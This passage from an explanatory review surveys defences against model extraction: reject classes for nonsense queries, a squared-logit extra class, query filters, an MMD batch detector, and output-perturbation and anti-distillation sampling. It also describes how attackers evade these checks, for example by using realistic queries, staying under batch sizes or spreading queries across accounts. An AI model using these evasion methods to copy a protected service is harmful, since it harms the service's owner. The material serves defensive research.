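A confidence threshold alone works badly because the original classifier is almost as confident on meaningless text as on real text. On SST-2, the threshold lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and still missed nearly two-thirds of the meaningless texts. The "invalid" class caught at least 95% of them on all five of Gupta and colleagues' tasks and lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points. On MNLI, the classifier gave about 15 wrong answers in every hundred instead of 13. Some of the extra errors are presumably real texts that the classifier rejected, but the paper doesn't count them separately.

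These classifiers had trained on every kind of nonsense in the test. Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind and tested them on the others. A classifier trained only on shuffled text caught over 98% of texts with their words sorted or reversed, but only 49% of texts with half their tokens replaced by random ones. A classifier trained only on sorted copies of the other text in a pair caught 1% of the texts with random tokens. Learning to recognise jumbled word order evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise the wrong words.

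This matters for extraction because random-word queries have both problems. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such queries or try to copy the protected classifiers. Their results show that a developer can teach a model to reject nonsense with little effort, but SQuAD 2.0 is more direct evidence that rejection hinders copying.

### A class for inputs far from the data

Training examples can't cover every strange input, and an ordinary "invalid" class may fail on inputs much stranger than its examples. In a ReLU network, the "invalid" logit is a piecewise affine function of the input, like the other logits, so a normal class's logit can exceed it far from the data.

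Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, fixed this by changing the formula for the extra class. If $r_1, \dots, r_d$ are the entries of the representation that reaches the output layer, the extra logit is

$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, r_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The normal logits are still weighted sums of the entries themselves. Squares grow faster, so the extra class has the highest logit once the entries are large enough.

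For example, suppose the representation is a single number $r$, the logits for "positive" and "negative" are $2r$ and $-2r$, and the logit for the extra class is $0.1r^2 - 5$. At $r = 2$, the three logits are 4, −4 and −4.6, and the probability of "positive" is over 99.9%. At $r = 30$, they are 60, −60 and 85, so the extra class has a probability of almost 100% and the classifier rejects the input. Without the extra class, the probability of "positive" would have been almost 100%.

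Rashid and colleagues proved that, with this formula, no normal class's probability can approach 1 as an input moves further and further away. For ReLU networks, under much the same assumption as Hein and colleagues made, almost every such input ends up in the extra class.

They tested the method on five image datasets, training the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. They set each method to accept 95% of ordinary test images, then measured what share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. On inputs scaled far beyond the training data, a standard network accepted at least 99% and the new method none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the squared logit performed about the same as an ordinary extra class. On CIFAR-10, a standard network accepted 51.1% of these images, a network with an ordinary extra class 5.7%, and one with the squared logit 6.0%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.2%,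 27.5% and 25.9%.

So the formula helps the model reject extremely distant inputs, while the unrelated training images are mostly responsible for rejecting those closer to the data. A service using the same setting would reject one in twenty of its ordinary customers' images, and on CIFAR-100 it would still accept about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones.

The guarantee would add little for BERT, because BERT's normalisation already limits its logits and would also limit the squared one. The training examples would mainly determine whether a BERT classifier rejected random words, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Rashid and colleagues leave language models to future work.

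### Putting a filter in front of the victim

A service can also check each query for nonsense without changing the victim's training. Krishna and colleagues built their nonsense detector for this kind of check, in which the service returns a random answer to every query the detector flags.

Giving random labels to flagged queries is harsher on legitimate users than rejecting them, because a customer who gets the answer "unanswerable" can see that something went wrong, while a random label looks like any other. The filter can also flag more legitimate queries than attack queries. Suppose it is wrong about 1% of each, and one query in a thousand comes from an attacker. Out of 100,000 queries, it flags 99 of the attacker's 100 and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so about ten out of eleven random answers go to customers.

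Krishna and colleagues recommend such a filter only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real queries, such as question answering, because a service shouldn't punish customers for sending unusual but valid text. They also warn that a detector trained on one kind of nonsense may miss others. They measured how well their detector recognised nonsense queries, but didn't measure how good a copy an attacker could still make.

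### When the queries look normal

Rejecting nonsense helps only while the attacker's queries look like nonsense. On SQuAD 2.0, the victim answered about a fifth of the Wikipedia queries, whose passages were real, and that was enough for a fairly good copy. Dai and colleagues' sentiment copies were better still when the queries were real film reviews. A sentiment service can't reject film reviews, because its customers send them. Attackers can also adapt to a defence once they know about it.

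One response is to look at many queries together. A single sentence from Wikipedia may look like an ordinary request, but a thousand in a row probably won't. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, from June 2026, applies this idea using MMD, the measure of difference between two sets of vectors introduced above. A public sentence encoder turns each query into a vector. The detector then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with 20 batches of past legitimate queries, averages the results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The service sets this threshold by comparing legitimate batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

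The paper tested MMD on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, including attack queries made with the methods of Krishna and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues, and adapted six earlier detectors to the same test. The table shows the four whose false-alarm rates were lowest after MMD's. All figures are percentages of batches.

| Detector | False alarms on legitimate batches | Caught when 5% of queries are attacks | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
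|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 99.3 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100.0 |

A service with a million queries a day would check about 667 batches. At these rates, MMD would raise two false alarms a day and Mahalanobis distance would raise 95. This difference probably matters more in practice than the advantage Mahalanobis distance has when attacks are only 5% of the traffic.

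MMD needs large batches. On five of the pairings, with attacks making up 10% of the queries, it detected 93.6% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of batches of 100. Dai and colleagues needed only a few hundred queries for some of their copies, so an attack could be over before a service had collected a full batch from that customer.

The detector also depends heavily on clean records of past traffic. In one test, the false-alarm rate was 1.1% with clean records and stayed the same when attack queries made up 1% of them. When attack queries made up 5%, the rate rose to 62.7% because legitimate batches no longer matched the records. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, which could have a similar effect.

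The low false-alarm rate may be somewhat optimistic too. For most pairings, the legitimate queries came from the victim's own task dataset, so a film-review classifier, for example, was tested with only film reviews as legitimate queries. Real customers would send more varied text, which would make an attack harder to distinguish from normal use.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, found this limit when it tested ten defences for language models, including the MMD detector. The detector recognised an attack that generated its queries from templates and follow-up questions. But when the attacker took queries from a fixed collection of real user requests and benchmark questions, the detector could hardly distinguish them from legitimate traffic. This would be expected, because the detector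 uses only the text of the queries, and that text doesn't reveal an attacker who asks the same kinds of question as a customer.

### Defences that don't look for unusual queries

A service could instead try to make its answers less useful for training, whatever the queries look like. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, point out that most existing defences assume out-of-distribution queries, and propose one that doesn't. The defender trains a replacement for the victim to stay close to the original's answers on normal inputs while making a student trained on the replacement's answers do badly.

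The second goal makes this a two-level problem, because judging a replacement requires working out what the best student could learn from it. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by altering the defender's own data to simulate an attacker's queries. The final defence combines several distilled models with different architectures. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would protect a text model. Legitimate users also get the substitute's answers, which can only approximate the original victim's.

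Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, keep the victim and change only the probabilities it returns. They assume that the attacker has unlabelled images from the same source as the victim's training data, so there are no unusual queries to find. A small network stands in for the attacker's student. For each query, the method estimates how much worse this stand-in would become if it learned to give class $y$ more probability. If $\Delta$ is the vector of these estimates and $p$ the victim's probabilities, the service returns

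$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + \lambda(x)\,\Delta\big)$$

For each query, the strength $\lambda(x)$ is the largest value, up to a chosen maximum, that keeps the victim's preferred class ahead by a small margin. Suppose the victim gives a picture 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "truck", and $\Delta$ favours "truck". The service might then return 49% for "cat", 47% for "truck" and 4% for "dog". The label is still correct, but a student that matches these probabilities learns to rate "truck" almost as likely as "cat" for this picture.

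Students trained on the altered probabilities lost 29.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. The victim's accuracy didn't change, because its top label for every input stayed the same.

The limit on $\lambda$ is essential because the victim is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it typically gave all classes other than its top prediction a combined probability below one in a million. A weak change to its logits had no visible effect, but a strong one began to change labels, starting with the images it classified with the lowest confidence. Without the limit, harming the CIFAR-10 student by the same amount would have lowered the victim's own accuracy by 32.9 points.

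Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the method does nothing to stop copying from hard labels. This would be a serious weakness for text classifiers, since Krishna and colleagues' copies lost less than a point of accuracy when trained on hard labels. The method does not harm customers who use only the label, but it would harm those who rely on the probabilities, for instance to send doubtful cases to a person.

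Liu and colleagues' benchmark included the original version of this method, which was designed for language models. This defence hindered the attack that used generated questions but had little effect on two attacks that used queries from the fixed collection. A method that rewrote the victim's answers hindered copying more consistently, though only modestly.

Language models allow another defense because their answers are partly random. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for countering attackers who spread queries over many accounts to avoid attention. The method sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers used to generate the answer. A customer with one account gets new random numbers every time, so the answers are still independent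 and have the same distribution as they would without the method. But if fifty accounts each send their first query about the same topic, all fifty answers use the same random numbers and tend to be similar. The attacker therefore pays for fifty answers but gets much less variety than fifty independent ones would provide.

In the simplest case, all $K$ accounts send the same $T$ queries and receive only $T$ different answers in total. The standard bound on the gap between a student's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With fifty accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be with independent answers.

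To test this on language models, Diao and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and asked it each question in ten different phrasings. Because real systems would sometimes group queries wrongly, they made similar questions share random numbers only 70% of the time. The table shows the students' accuracy on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and programming tasks (HumanEval).

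| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on independent answers | Trained on linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Linking the answers reduced the students' gains by 19% to 44%. This slows copying but doesn't prevent it, since every student still improved considerably. Linking would also give less varied answers to organisations that have a good reason to send similar questions from many accounts, such as researchers running large evaluations.

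The method can't protect the classifiers that Krishna and colleagues copied. A fine-tuned BERT model normally gives the same text the same probabilities every time, so the method has no randomness to link.
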